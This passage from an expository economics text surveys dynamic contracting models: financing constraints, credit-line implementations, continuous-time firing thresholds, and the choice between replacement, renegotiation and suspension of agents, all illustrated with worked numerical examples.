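In business lending, the principal can also respond to bad results by lending less. *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics* (Clementi and Hopenhayn, 2006) studies an entrepreneur who needs a lender to pay for a project's start-up costs and for working capital each period. The project either succeeds or brings in nothing, and more working capital raises the revenue from a success. The lender cannot see the revenue, so the entrepreneur can keep the money and claim the project failed.

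This problem concerns diverted money rather than the withheld effort of the earlier examples, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2004) note in *Dynamic Security Design* that the two analyses coincide when the agent chooses between two levels of effort, except that an effort model also requires checking that the principal always wants the agent to work.

Clementi and Hopenhayn call the entrepreneur's promised value equity. The entrepreneur admits to a success only if doing so raises future equity by at least the repayment that the lender demands. As in the three-period example, the best contract delays the entrepreneur's reward, so the lender takes all the revenue until equity is high enough. If a success brings in R and has probability p, the entrepreneur's equity V becomes

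- (V + (1 − p)R)/δ after a success;
- (V − pR)/δ after a failure.

Suppose p = 0.5, δ = 0.99, equity is 5 and a success would bring in 0.3. Equity then rises to about 5.20 after a success and falls to about 4.90 after a failure. The difference between these two values, discounted by one period, equals the 0.3 that the entrepreneur could have kept.

A larger loan would let the entrepreneur hide more revenue, so it would require a larger gap between the two new values. A wide gap hurts the lender because a fall in equity generally does more harm than an equal rise does good. The firm therefore operates below its efficient size until its equity is large. In Clementi and Hopenhayn's simulations, capital always rises after a success and falls after a failure.

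Eventually, either the lender closes the firm after a long enough run of failures, or the firm's equity becomes large enough to finance the efficient size forever. In the simulations, the efficient amount of working capital is about 0.07 per period, and equity must reach about 17.1. At that point the entrepreneur is in the same position as someone with about 6.8 in the bank, which earns enough interest to cover all future working capital.

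If the lender could see the revenue, the firm would start at its efficient size and never grow, shrink or close. All the growth and failure in the model therefore come from the incentive problem, and the firms that close have the same prospects of success as those that survive. The model also matches several patterns in data on real firms, including that older and larger firms are less likely to fail and that the risk of failure rises for a time after a firm starts and then declines. Clementi and Hopenhayn acknowledge, however, that models without moral hazard produce similar patterns. In one, owners gradually learn how productive their firms are and close the weak ones. The patterns alone are therefore not enough to determine whether lenders are closing unlucky firms or owners are closing weak ones.

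### Credit lines and cash reserves

*Optimal Long-Term Financial Contracting* (DeMarzo and Fishman, 2007) shows that a lender can implement such a contract with a credit line, long-term debt and shares, without calculating promised values. The unused part of the credit line serves as the score. The firm draws on the line when revenue is too low to pay its debts and repays it when revenue is high. It pays dividends once it has repaid the line, and it risks closure once it has used up the line and cannot pay its debts.

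Suppose an entrepreneur owns half the firm's shares and gets 0.5 units of personal benefit from each unit of revenue stolen. The firm has a credit limit of 10 and has drawn 4. The entrepreneur could draw the remaining 6 and pay it out as a dividend, receiving 3, so the promised value must be 3 for the entrepreneur to be willing to continue. Using one unit of revenue to repay the credit line raises the promised value by 0.5, the same amount the entrepreneur would gain by stealing it. After a bad period, the firm draws on the credit line and the promised value falls.

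Biais and colleagues use the firm's cash reserves instead. The entrepreneur again holds shares, and the firm pays dividends only when its reserves reach an upper threshold. When reserves run low, the firm has to shrink or close.

In their model the entrepreneur is more impatient than the financiers, so delaying pay has a cost. The best contract starts paying the entrepreneur while the firm could still be closed, and that risk never disappears. Clementi and Hopenhayn's entrepreneur is as patient as the lender and can wait to be paid until the risk is gone.

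The initial score depends on bargaining power. Biais and colleagues find that financiers with more power start the entrepreneur at a lower promised value, which reduces the joint surplus. In the two-period example, the principal likewise prefers to start the agent at 0.60, although the joint surplus would be higher at 1.20.

### Why termination may be random

When results arrive one at a time, a failure can leave the score between zero and the dismissal threshold. Suppose the earlier example lasts five periods and the agent succeeds once and then fails three times. The promised value goes from 0.6 to 2.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2. The principal still owes the agent 0.2 but cannot motivate another period of work for less than 0.6.

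Rather than pay the agent 0.2 to leave, the principal does better to hold a lottery that keeps the agent with probability one third and otherwise ends the job without payment. An agent who stays gets a promised value of 0.6, so the lottery is also worth 0.2 to the agent. The principal expects a profit of 0.30/3 = 0.10 from the last period instead of a loss of 0.20.

Clementi and Hopenhayn derive the same rule as Biais and colleagues. Below the threshold, the chance of survival equals the promised value divided by the threshold. An entrepreneur whose promised value is half the threshold has a 50% chance of continuing, and if they continue, their promised value resets to the threshold. In Clementi and Hopenhayn's model, such a lottery makes the firm more valuable than any fixed rule for closing it would.

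A private lottery would be hard to trust. In the example, the principal earns 0.30 by keeping the agent and nothing after dismissal, so the principal would always claim that the agent had won. Biais and colleagues offer an alternative for projects that can operate at any scale, with costs and returns proportional to size. The financiers close two thirds of the project and continue with the rest, instead of keeping the whole project with probability one third. The entrepreneur's promised value is still 0.2 in total, but it is now 0.6 for each unit of the remaining project, which is enough to motivate effort.

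A lottery is necessary because each result moves the score by a sizeable amount. As periods get shorter, each result moves the score less, and the range of scores that require a lottery shrinks toward zero.

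## The firing threshold in continuous time

When results arrive in a continuous stream, the principal no longer needs a lottery. In *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006) derive the best contract for this case. The agent, an entrepreneur with little money, runs a risky but profitable project with funds from investors, who cannot tell whether a poor result reflects bad luck or theft. In the basic model, both sides are bound by the contract and nobody else can run the project. The agent loses the job when promised value falls to a lower boundary and is paid only when it reaches an upper one.

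### Cash flows and promised value

Over a short interval dt, the project's cumulative cash flow Y changes by

dY = μ dt + σ dZ.

Here μ is the average cash flow per year and σ measures the noise. The term dZ is a small step of Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, in which changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed.

In *A Continuous-Time Agency Model of Optimal Contracting and Capital Structure*, DeMarzo and Sannikov (2004) give an example in which a project brings in an average of 10 a year (μ = 10) with a standard deviation of 20 (σ = 20), so it loses money in about three years out of ten even if the agent is honest. Over a day, the average is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 1, so one day's result provides almost no evidence of whether the agent is stealing.

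Only the agent sees the true cash flow. An agent who hides one unit of cash keeps a fraction λ of it (0.8 in the example) and loses the rest in hiding it. The example also works with hidden effort. If shirking reduces the average cash flow from 10 to 0 and gives the agent a private benefit of 8, the agent again gains 0.8 for each unit the investors lose.

The investors discount future money at r = 10% a year, and the agent, who is less patient, at γ = 15%. When the contract ends, the agent gets an outside option worth R = 0, and the investors sell the assets for L = 65. With an honest agent, the project would be worth 10/0.10 = 100 if it ran forever, so closing it always destroys value.

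The agent's promised value W changes according to

dW = γW dt − dI + β(dY − μ dt).

- The first term is growth. If the investors postpone pay, they must owe the agent more later, and the debt grows at the agent's own discount rate.
- The second term, dI, is pay. Whatever the agent receives now, the investors no longer owe.
- The third term is the response to results. The bracket is the part of the cash flow that differs from its average, and β is the amount by which W changes for each unit of it.

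Suppose β is 0.8, W is 24 and the project loses 3.5 over a quarter of a year in which the agent receives no pay. Growth adds about 0.9 to W. The project earns 2.5 in an average quarter, so this result is 6 below average and lowers W by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. W ends the quarter at about 20.1.

DeMarzo and Sannikov derive this form of contract rather than assuming it. An agent's expected total payoff changes only when news arrives, and the cash flow is the only news. The martingale representation theorem then implies that every such change equals some sensitivity β times the unexpected part of the cash flow. Any contract therefore has a β, which may vary with time and with the agent's record.

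### How strongly results must count

An agent who hides one unit of cash gains λ immediately and loses β in promised value, so honesty is the best choice if β is at least λ. DeMarzo and Sannikov show that if this condition holds at every moment, the agent cannot gain from any plan of theft. In the two-period example, a success had to be worth 2 more to the agent than a failure for the same reason.

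The contract also works if the agent can save in secret. The agent does better to report cash at once than to hide it in good times and report it in bad times to avoid dismissal, because secret savings earn less than γ, while reported cash raises a promised value that grows at γ.

If the investors set β above λ, the agent would behave no better, but the agent's promised value would be more volatile and so more likely to reach the firing threshold. The best contract therefore sets β equal to λ at all times.

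At that level, the agent neither gains nor loses by stealing. The model assumes that an indifferent agent is honest. Investors who are uncomfortable with this assumption could set β slightly higher, which would lead to slightly more dismissals.

### The investors' equation

Let b(W) be the highest profit the investors can expect when they owe the agent W. Between the two boundaries, it satisfies

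rb(W) = μ + γW b′(W) + ½λ²σ² b″(W).

The left side is the return the investors require on the value of their claim. The right side shows where the return comes from:

- μ is the expected cash flow.
- γW b′(W) is the effect of growth in the agent's promised value. The slope b′(W) gives the change in the investors' value when they owe the agent one unit more.
- ½λ²σ² b″(W) is the effect of noise. A fall in W hurts the investors more than an equal rise helps them, because it brings closure nearer. In mathematical terms, b is concave, so b″ is negative and noise is a cost.

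The equation has many solutions. Three conditions at the boundaries pick out the right one and also determine the upper boundary, W1.

**At the dismissal threshold, b(R) = L.** The agent can secure at least R under any contract by stealing a little until the relationship ends. If W has fallen to R, the investors cannot lower it after another bad result, so they cannot keep motivating the agent. They end the contract and collect L. In the earlier examples with separate periods, the agent needed a score at least 0.6 above the outside option to absorb one more failure. In continuous time, the next loss can be arbitrarily small, so the threshold falls to the outside option.

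At the payment boundary, b′(W1) = −1. Paying the agent one unit costs the investors one unit. Below W1, raising W by one unit costs them less, because it also makes closure less likely. They therefore pay nothing until W reaches W1, then pay just enough to keep W from rising further.

**The condition b″(W1) = 0 also holds at the payment boundary.** It ensures that W1 is the best place to start paying. Combined with the investors' equation, it gives rb(W1) + γW1 = μ, which means the investors' required return and the growth of the agent's claim together use up the whole expected cash flow. A higher W1 would make dismissal less likely, but the postponed pay grows at 15% a year while the investors discount it at only 10%.

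To solve for the contract, one can guess W1, use the last two conditions to find b and its slope there, and follow the equation down to R. If b(R) comes out at L, the guess was right. In the example, W1 is about 48, and the equation balances as follows:

| Promised value W | Expected cash flow | Effect of growth | Effect of noise | Investors' return, rb | Investors' value, b | Joint value, b + W |
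|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 10 | 0 | −3.5 | 6.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 24 | 10 | −3.0 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 51 | 75 |
| 48 | 10 | −7.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 28 | 76 |

Noise reduces the project's value most near the threshold, where a small loss can close the project. Even at the upper boundary, the two parties together expect 76, compared with 100 if the agent could not steal. The difference of 24 comes from the risk of future closure and the cost of making an impatient agent wait for pay.

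### The contract as a credit line

The credit line that DeMarzo and Fishman used for separate periods also works here. In the example, the entrepreneur holds 80% of the shares, and the firm issues long-term debt of 10 and can borrow up to 60 more on a credit line. If the firm has drawn M, the entrepreneur's promised value is

W = R + λ(60 − M).

When the firm has drawn nothing on its credit line, W is 48. A loss that adds 10 to the balance lowers W by 8, and the firm defaults when the balance reaches 60 and W reaches 0. As before, the firm pays dividends only after it has repaid what it has drawn.

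The contract leaves the timing of dividends to the entrepreneur, who might draw the whole credit line, pay the money out as dividends and let the firm default. The long-term debt must be the right size to prevent this. At the credit limit, the firm owes 9 a year in interest on the credit line at 15% and 1 on the long-term debt at 10%, which together equal the average cash flow of 10. If the firm had more long-term debt, the entrepreneur would do better to draw the whole credit line immediately. If it had less, the entrepreneur would repay the credit line and then hoard cash in the firm to delay closure, instead of paying dividends.

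DeMarzo and Sannikov follow one simulated firm, which exhausts its credit line after 2.7 years. Its creditors are owed 70 and recover 65 from selling the assets. This firm was unlucky, because a numerical solution for the same example gives an average life of about 15 years for a firm that starts with its credit line undrawn.

Under this contract, shareholders would rather reduce risk, at least when the firm owes more than its assets would fetch, because more risk makes default more likely and a default ends their dividends. The entrepreneur doesn't care either way, because their expected payoff changes in direct proportion to the balance on the credit line. Shareholders of other indebted firms, by contrast, usually have the same reason to gamble as Stiglitz and Weiss's borrowers.

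### Why honest agents all lose the job

Under this contract, the agent never steals or shirks, so the unexpected part of the cash flow is pure luck. The investors therefore know that every dismissal that happens as the contract intends is a false dismissal, as in the simpler models of pure moral hazard.

Every agent is also dismissed eventually. W moves randomly between a lower boundary, R, where the contract ends, and an upper boundary, W1, where further good results bring pay instead of a higher W. Even the most successful agent is therefore never more than W1 − R away from dismissal, and a long enough run of losses can cover that distance. Suppose an agent at W1, the safest position, has a 15% chance of such a run over the next five years. Agents with a lower W face a higher risk, so at most 85% of agents remain after five years, 72% after ten and fewer than 4% after a century.

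A long career gives agents no protection beyond their current promised value. An agent whose promised value is 10 after thirty years in the job has the same prospects as a new agent who starts at 10. In Dutta and Radner's scheme and in Clementi and Hopenhayn's model, by contrast, a successful agent can become safe or nearly so.

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, the agent is less patient than the investors, so postponing pay until the job is safe is too expensive. If both were equally patient, the investors would want to postpone pay forever, because normally distributed losses have no upper limit and a larger cushion would always be useful.

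The result that only honest agents lose their jobs depends on two further conditions. The first is that effort is always worth the cost of motivating it. Shirking, unlike stealing, can do only limited damage. If it lowers the cash flow little enough, the best contract allows it after some performance histories, for example by paying the agent a fixed wage to stay on without working.

The second condition is that the investors know how tempted the agent is. DeMarzo and Sannikov consider investors who believe that the agent's discount rate is between 10% and 11%. If they design the contract for 11%, they lose at most about 2.5% of the payoff they could have had. If they design it for a lower rate and the true rate is higher, they lose about 90%, because the agent chooses to draw the whole credit line and default immediately. Investors rarely know an agent's discount rate to within a percentage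 point, so it seems wise to assume an impatient agent and accept the small loss.

### How long an honest agent lasts

A simplified example shows how quickly luck alone can get an agent fired. Suppose R = 0, W1 = 20, the agent starts at W = 10, and the noise in promised value, λσ, is 5 per year. The example omits the growth term γW to simplify the arithmetic, so only luck moves W until it reaches a boundary.

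Let T(W) be the average time until dismissal. As time passes, the expected time remaining must fall at the same rate on average, which gives

½(λσ)² T″(W) = −1.

An agent at 0 has no time left, so T(0) = 0. At W1, the agent receives any further gains as pay, and T′(W1) = 0. The solution is

T(W) = W(2W1 − W)/(λσ)² = 10 × 30/25 = 12 years.

The spread around the average is wide. About 38% of these agents lose the job within five years and half within eight, although none of them has done anything wrong.

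Now suppose an agent always shirks, and the lower cash flow reduces W by 1 a year. The equation becomes ½(λσ)² T″(W) − T′(W) = −1, where the term −T′(W) accounts for this steady decline, and the average time in the job falls to 6.9 years. The table also shows a working agent with twice the noise and the same W1.

| Agent | Noise in W, λσ | Average time in the job | Chance of dismissal within five years |
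|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 5 | 12 years | 38% |
| Shirks throughout | 5 | 6.9 years | 53% |
| Works | 10 | 3 years | 81% |

Doubling the noise shortens the average career by three quarters, because the average time depends on the square of λσ, whereas shirking shortens it by less than half. An honest agent in the noisier job therefore lasts less than half as long as a shirker in the quieter one, so comparing career lengths across the two jobs is a bad way to detect shirking.

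The threat still works, even though nearly half of the shirkers keep their jobs for five years. With no growth term and no discounting, a working agent who starts at 10 receives average pay of 10 over the whole career. A shirker gets a private benefit of 1 a year for 6.9 years but only 3.1 in pay, which also totals 10, so the agent is indifferent between working and shirking, as the condition β = λ implies. Much of the shirker's loss comes from missed pay, since a shirker reaches the upper boundary less often.

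### What changes when W can grow and the boundary can move

The growth term pushes W upward, away from dismissal, so leaving it out makes careers look too short. If γ is 15%, the working agent in the simplified example lasts about 36 years on average instead of 12. Growth is proportional to W, so it has the strongest effect on agents with a high W and little effect on those close to the threshold.

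Investors can also respond to noise by raising the payment boundary. DeMarzo and Sannikov compare otherwise identical projects with different levels of noise. Each has an average cash flow of 10 and a liquidation value of 25, and the agent can steal without any loss (λ = 1). The discount rates are again 10% and 15%. Solving the equations numerically, with a noise level of 10 added to their three cases, gives approximately:

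| Noise, σ | Payment boundary, W1 | Long-term debt | Average time to dismissal, starting at W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 60 | 210 years |
| 10 | 46 | 31 | 90 years |
| 12.5 | 55 | 18 | 70 years |
| 19.07 | 74 | −11 | 40 years |

When noise doubles from 5 to 10, W1 rises from 26 to 46 and the average career shortens from about 210 years to 90. If W1 stayed at 26, the average would drop to about 10 years. The higher W1 therefore prevents most of the additional dismissals, but it makes the agent wait longer for pay and lowers the investors' profit.

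These careers are far longer than any real one because the projects are very profitable relative to the noise and the agents start at the safest point. The direction of the effect is more informative than the number of years. Where results are noisier, a well-designed contract should allow larger losses before dismissal, but agents should still lose their jobs sooner.

A noisier project needs a longer credit line and can support less long-term debt. At a noise level of 19.07, the debt is negative, so the firm keeps a deposit with the lender. The interest it earns on this deposit makes the entrepreneur willing to keep running the firm despite the heavy interest on a long credit line. DeMarzo and Sannikov suggest that this may explain why some firms hold cash at low interest while borrowing at a higher rate. If noise rises any further, investors will not put up the 30 needed to start the project,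 even though it would be worth 100 with an honest agent.

A higher liquidation value shrinks the cushion. Investors lose less by closing the project, so they have less reason to protect the agent from bad luck, and W1 falls. A higher average cash flow makes closure more costly and raises W1. At a given level of noise, a hard worker is therefore more exposed to dismissal when investors have less to lose from closing the project.

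### A risk-averse agent and a second exit

In Sannikov's model, the agent dislikes risk, chooses from a range of effort levels and is as patient as the principal. Output again follows a Brownian motion, but its average now depends on effort. The principal observes output and pays the agent a continuous wage, which the agent spends at once.

Promised value again summarizes the whole record, but it now measures utility instead of money. The principal chooses the wage, the effort level, and how sensitive promised value is to output. More effort requires higher sensitivity, which exposes the agent to more risk. The principal must compensate a risk-averse agent for this risk, and so demands less effort when the compensation is expensive. Effort therefore usually rises over some ranges of promised value and falls over others.

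The relationship can end at either of two points. At the low exit, the agent's promised value has fallen to zero, the lowest level the principal can impose. Any chance of future pay would be worth something even to an agent who never worked again, so the principal can deliver zero only by ending pay permanently. At the high exit, the agent stops working and receives a constant income for life because, as Spear and Wang argued, a rich agent is too expensive to motivate. Sannikov adds that the high exit comes even before the cost of compensating the agent for effort exceeds the value of the output, because the principal must also pay the agent for bearing risk.

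DeMarzo and Sannikov's agent is risk-neutral and so never reaches a high exit. Good results bring that agent dividends, and the job continues.

Sannikov calls the range of promised values just above the low exit a probationary interval, in which the agent works without pay. Withholding the wage makes promised value rise as fast as possible and moves the agent away from dismissal. DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract also withholds pay, but does so all the way up to W1. A risk-averse agent values a steady income, so delaying all pay for that long would be wasteful. In Sannikov's contract, the wage rises gradually with promised value above the probationary interval.

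Sannikov simulates a group of identical agents under one such contract. They start near the low exit, but more of them end up at the high one because their promised value tends to rise throughout. Their incomes diverge over time, and average effort declines as more of them stop working. All of them follow the recommended effort while employed, so only luck determines who retires on a comfortable income and who leaves with nothing.

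An agent with an outside option will quit before promised value reaches zero, so the principal has less to threaten them with. The best contract then defers more of the agent's pay, to keep promised value away from the point at which the agent would leave. It also relies more on immediate rewards for good results, and the agent puts in less effort at any given wage.

Later work has cast doubt on how general the high exit is. *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?* (2020) reexamines the model and allows the two parties to have different discount rates. It finds that, depending on the agent's preferences, the principal either grants paid retirement after good results once the agent's promised value is high enough, as Sannikov found, or never does. The case for dismissal after bad results is stronger because it needs only a lower limit on what the principal can take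 away.

Even with a fixed end date, the agent stops working before the contract ends with positive probability in *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026). Whatever the contract's length, the principal also has reason to promise the agent some compensation at the outset, which the paper calls a "Golden Hello".

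## Replacement, renegotiation and suspension

When the agent's promised value falls to the threshold in DeMarzo and Sannikov's basic contract, the investors close a project that would still make money. In practice, they could hire a successor, give the same agent another chance, or suspend the agent without pay. An agent who expects one of these responses has less, or sometimes more, to fear from bad results.

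### What a successor costs

DeMarzo and Sannikov extend their model to investors who can replace the agent at a cost c. The successor starts at W*, the promised value at which the investors' profit b is highest, so dismissal is worth

L = b(W*) − c.

In the basic model, L was a fixed sale price. When the investors can replace the agent, L depends on the profit they expect from the next agent, which depends on what they will get when they dismiss that agent. The investors must therefore determine L and b together, but the contract otherwise has the same form.

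Take the project from the earlier example, but assume that nobody would buy its assets. Solving the equations numerically gives approximately:

| Replacement cost, c | Payoff from dismissal, L | Credit limit | New agent's promised value, W* | New agent's average time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 72 | 7 | 7 years |
| 5 | 35 | 78 | 14 | 18 years |
| 10 | 25 | 82 | 19 | 27 years |

If replacement cost almost nothing, L would be about 56. A cost of 10 reduces it by about 31, because the investors expect to pay that cost again each time a successor is dismissed. To delay paying it, they tolerate more poor performance from every agent before dismissal. The credit limit rises by only about a seventh between the top and bottom rows, but the average career nearly quadruples, partly because new agents start further from the threshold.

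An agent who enjoys running the firm loses that enjoyment on dismissal. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, private benefits that would be worth 5 if the job lasted forever have the same effect on the contract as lowering the agent's outside option by 5. This strengthens the threat of dismissal, so investors can offer both a larger credit line and more long-term debt.

*Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* finds a similar trade-off for trading partners who rely on the prospect of future business to enforce their agreement. A strict minimum standard gives strong incentives now but ends more relationships that would have been valuable later. A forgiving standard matters more when the partners create a lot of value together.

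### Replacing a manager who has done well

Some firms replace managers for reasons other than discipline. Anderson, Bustamante and colleagues (2016), in *Agency, Firm Growth, and Managerial Turnover*, study a firm that needs a new manager to take each growth opportunity, for example because the current one doesn't know how to enter a new market. Opportunities arrive at random, and the firm loses any it doesn't take at once.

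Deferred pay is more expensive when a growth opportunity could cost the manager the job. Suppose the firm has promised a manager 10, the manager's discount rate is 15%, and such an opportunity has a 10% chance of arriving in a year. Without that risk, the promise has to grow by 1.5 a year while the firm pays nothing. With the risk, it has to grow by 2.5, because the manager may never collect. Firms with good growth prospects therefore pay their managers earlier.

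Severance pay is not optimal in this model. The firm does better to spend the money on promising the manager more for staying, because that also makes a wasteful dismissal for bad results less likely.

Some firms in the model take every opportunity to grow by replacing the manager. Others take these opportunities only after bad results, which gives a successful manager some job protection. A manager with a high promised value is far from the firing threshold, so the firm has more to gain from keeping that manager. Firms with worse agency problems are more likely to give this protection, and so they grow more slowly.

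Anderson and colleagues compare these predictions with data on US public companies from 1992 to 2013. They measure growth prospects by the industry's average Q (market value relative to assets) at about the time a chief executive started. After controlling for past performance, the probability of turnover was 0.82 percentage points higher where average Q was one standard deviation higher. The overall turnover rate was 8.4%. This result fits the model, but it could also arise because executives in growing industries get more outside offers.

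### When the agent's market value changes

Wang and Yang (2022), in *Optimal CEO turnover*, allow a chief executive's market value to change over time. In their model, a firm can end the contract for three reasons:

- to punish bad results;
- to let the outside market provide some of the pay that the firm would otherwise owe;
- to hire a cheaper successor.

The second and least familiar reason is that a job elsewhere can cover most of what a firm owes its chief executive. If the firm owes future pay worth 10 and another employer offers a job worth 9, ending the contract costs the firm 1 instead of 10, although it also loses the executive's work.

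The contract ends when the executive's outside value is high or low enough. If it is high, the firm may first make a counter-offer, and an executive who still leaves does so voluntarily. A low outside value makes dismissal a harsher punishment, which may explain the forced departures. Wang and Yang fit the model to US data and find that worsening moral hazard could account for increases in the level and variance of executive pay and in forced turnover, though their calibration does not rule out other causes.

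*A Dynamic Principal Agent Problem with One-sided Commitment* (2022) considers a principal who prefers to offer a contract that is attractive at the start and accept that the agent may quit later, rather than promise enough to keep the agent whatever happens in the market. The agent leaves when the value of staying falls to a barrier that moves with outside opportunities, and the principal then hires someone else. An agent can therefore leave because the barrier has risen, even if performance has not changed.

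An entrepreneur may also be able to leave and start again. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's version, an entrepreneur who could get a contract worth 30 from new investors after two years has an outside option of 30 × e^(−0.15 × 2), or about 22. A shorter delay raises the outside option, and the investors respond by reducing the credit line and the long-term debt. If the entrepreneur could start again at once and at no cost, the investors could not hold promised value below the point where their own profit peaks. Renegotiation with the existing investors has the same effect.

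### Renegotiating at the threshold

The investors and the agent sometimes both want to cancel a dismissal when the time comes. If the investors' profit rises with the agent's promised value at the dismissal threshold (b′(R) > 0), restoring some of that value would benefit both. If b′(R) < 0, restoring it would cost the investors money, so they have no reason to cancel the dismissal.

In the example from the basic model, the investors could sell the assets for 65 and the slope b′(R) is about −0.3, so the threat to close the firm is credible. The slope becomes positive if the sale price is below about 56. At a price of 40, the investors' profit rises from 40 at a promised value of 0 to a peak of about 43 at a promised value of 12. When the agent reaches the threshold, the creditors would therefore do better to forgive about 15 of the credit line debt than to close the firm.

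When replacement is costly, investors always do better by renegotiating with the current agent than by dismissing him. A successor would start at W*, the peak of the investors' value function, leaving them with an expected payoff of b(W*) − c after paying the replacement cost c. They could restart the current agent at W* for free and expect b(W*). Because all agents have the same ability, a successor offers no benefit to offset the cost.

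An agent who expects to be forgiven when his promised value reaches the dismissal threshold will not act as if the threat of dismissal were real. A contract is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never both prefer to replace it. This requires that the investors' profit never rise with the agent's promised value over the range of values possible under the contract, so the lower boundary moves up from R to R*, where b′(R*) = 0. R* is at the peak of a new profit curve, which is lower than the old one because the investors have less power to punish the agent.

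With a sale price of 40, R* is about 14 and the credit limit falls from 76 to 60. The investors expect 40 at R*, the same as they would get by closing the firm. If they expected more from continuing, they wouldn't carry out any dismissal, and if they expected less, they would want to close the firm earlier. They can therefore never expect more than 40, whereas without renegotiation they could have funded a project that cost up to 43 to start. DeMarzo and Sannikov state the general condition that a renegotiation-proof contract can repay the investors only if the start-up cost is no more than the liquidation value.

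The investors still have to punish an agent at R* for further losses, or the agent would steal. They cannot lower promised value, because the parties would raise it again. The contract instead makes dismissal random. An agent who loses the job at R* loses about 14.4, so a cash loss of 1, which has to cost the agent 0.8, must bring a dismissal probability of 0.8/14.4, or about 6%. In general, the probability of still having the job is

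exp(−P/(R* − R)),

where P is the total amount by which losses would have pushed promised value below R*. When P reaches 10, about half of the agents have lost their jobs.

In the earlier example with separate periods, the principal had a reason to cheat in a private lottery. Here the investors get 40 whether the agent stays or goes, so they have no reason to cheat. The lottery can still lead them to dismiss one agent and keep another with an identical record.

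*New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting* (2021) applies the same approach to a principal who doesn't know the project's volatility. The principal plans for the worst level of volatility, and renegotiation again raises the lower boundary to the point where profit stops rising.

Full commitment and free renegotiation are both extremes. A bank that deals with thousands of borrowers may protect its reputation by refusing to forgive one of them, as in Stiglitz and Weiss's model. The owner of a small firm with a single manager has less reputation at stake and seems more likely to renegotiate.

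### Suspension instead of dismissal

In *Optimal Contracts with Shirking*, Zhu (2013) drops the assumption that the principal always wants the agent to work and finds two new contracts. In one, the agent earns periods of relaxation through good results. In the other, bad results lead to something like a suspension, during which the agent neither works nor gets paid.

Grochulski and Zhang ask when suspension is better than dismissal in Sannikov's model, where both parties discount the future at the same rate r. Suppose bad results have reduced promised value to the agent's outside option, R, so that the principal can no longer motivate effort. During a suspension, the agent does no work, so the principal doesn't need to motivate effort. The principal also pays nothing, so what it owes the agent grows with interest. Once promised value rises above R, the agent again has something to lose from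 further bad results.

A suspension of length dt raises promised value by rR dt and the principal's profit by b′(R) × rR dt. It also delays the moment when the principal can collect L, which costs rL dt. Suspension is therefore better if

R × b′(R) ≥ L,

where b is the principal's profit under the best contract that ends in dismissal.

The table applies this test to three agents when dismissal is worth 20 to the principal and r is 10%. The profit gains are invented.

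| Agent's outside option, R | Unpaid time needed to build a stake of 2 | Profit gained per unit of promised value, b′(R) | R × b′(R) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years | 6 | 6 | Dismiss |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 3 | 30 | Suspend |
| 20 | 1 year | 0.5 | 10 | Dismiss |

Suspension is worthwhile only when the agent's outside option is neither too low nor too high. With an outside option of 1, the principal owes the agent so little that interest takes years to rebuild a useful stake. With an outside option of 0, there is no balance to earn interest, so the suspension would never end. With an outside option of 20, the stake is rebuilt quickly, but the principal has to promise so much to keep the agent that resuming work brings little profit.

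A higher L increases the loss from waiting, so easy replacement favours dismissal. If L is 0, waiting causes no loss, and suspension is better than dismissal in every profitable relationship in which the agent's outside option is positive.

These results imply that better outside opportunities can make an agent less likely to leave, because they move the agent into the group that the principal suspends instead of dismissing. When suspension replaces dismissal, the agent leaves only by retiring after good results, so the average job lasts much longer. A small difference in either party's outside option can therefore produce a large difference in how long two similar jobs last.

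Grochulski and Zhang expect firms to dismiss people in low-level jobs, where replacements are cheap, and in top jobs, where people have good alternatives. They expect suspension in skilled jobs in the middle, but do not test this prediction. Formal unpaid suspension for poor results seems rare in such jobs, but Grochulski and Zhang count any underpaid task that requires no incentives as suspension. For example, a university might give a professor more teaching after a period of little research. A tedious task can even be better than idleness, because it makes the agent worse off now and so builds up the future reward faster.

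The right time to suspend also depends on patience. In Zhu's model, the principal is more patient than the agent and may suspend before the agent's stake runs out, because the loss from suspension comes immediately and the benefit comes later. In Grochulski and Zhang's model, the principal is as patient as the agent and waits until the stake runs out. The agent's promised value then returns to R repeatedly, and each return brings a vanishingly short suspension, but the suspensions add up to a positive amount of time.

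Switching an agent continually between work and suspension would be impractical if restarting work were expensive. *Punish Underperformance with Suspension* (Cao, Sun and Tian, 2024) adds a cost each time the agent returns to work. The agent's effort makes successes arrive more often, and suspension is a threat because it delays future pay. The principal has to weigh that threat against the cost of bringing the agent back.

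Renegotiation also limits suspension. At R*, the slope of the principal's profit is zero, so raising promised value brings no immediate gain. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it costs nothing, which requires L = 0. In that case, Grochulski and Zhang find a renegotiation-proof contract under which the agent is suspended at the boundary and never dismissed for bad results. If L is positive, random dismissal is the best the parties can do.

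### Evaluations that only the principal sees

In the contracts discussed so far, both parties agree on the results. But often only the principal knows how good the agent's work was, and can lie about it, for example when a senior lawyer judges a junior colleague's drafts.

In the one-period example, the agent needs a bonus of 2 for success. If only the principal sees the result, it can claim failure every time and avoid paying the bonus. The agent foresees this and shirks.

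The principal will tell the truth only if the two reports cost it the same. It could, for instance, set aside 2 and give it to the agent after a success or to a charity after a failure. The agent still has a reason to work, and the principal gains nothing by lying. But an agent who works fails one time in five, so the two parties lose an average of 0.4 to the charity. Economists call this burning money. Some of it is unavoidable here because the agent must do worse after a failure and the principal must not do better, so their combined payoff must fall.

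Dismissal can replace the payment to charity. The agent loses the future rent from the job. The principal stops paying the agent's wage but either loses the agent's output or pays a successor the same wage to produce it. If the principal hires a successor, the rent goes to the successor, much as the 2 went to the charity. This works only if dismissal leaves the principal neither better nor worse off. If successors were cheaper, the principal would accuse good workers of failing, and if they were costly to find, the principal would overlook real failures.

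Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2000) examines agreements that no court enforces and that each party keeps only to protect the relationship. If both parties see the same performance measures, the best agreement can use the same incentive scheme in every period. If the measures are private, the relationship may end even though both parties have kept the agreement, and the best contracts take the form of a termination rule.

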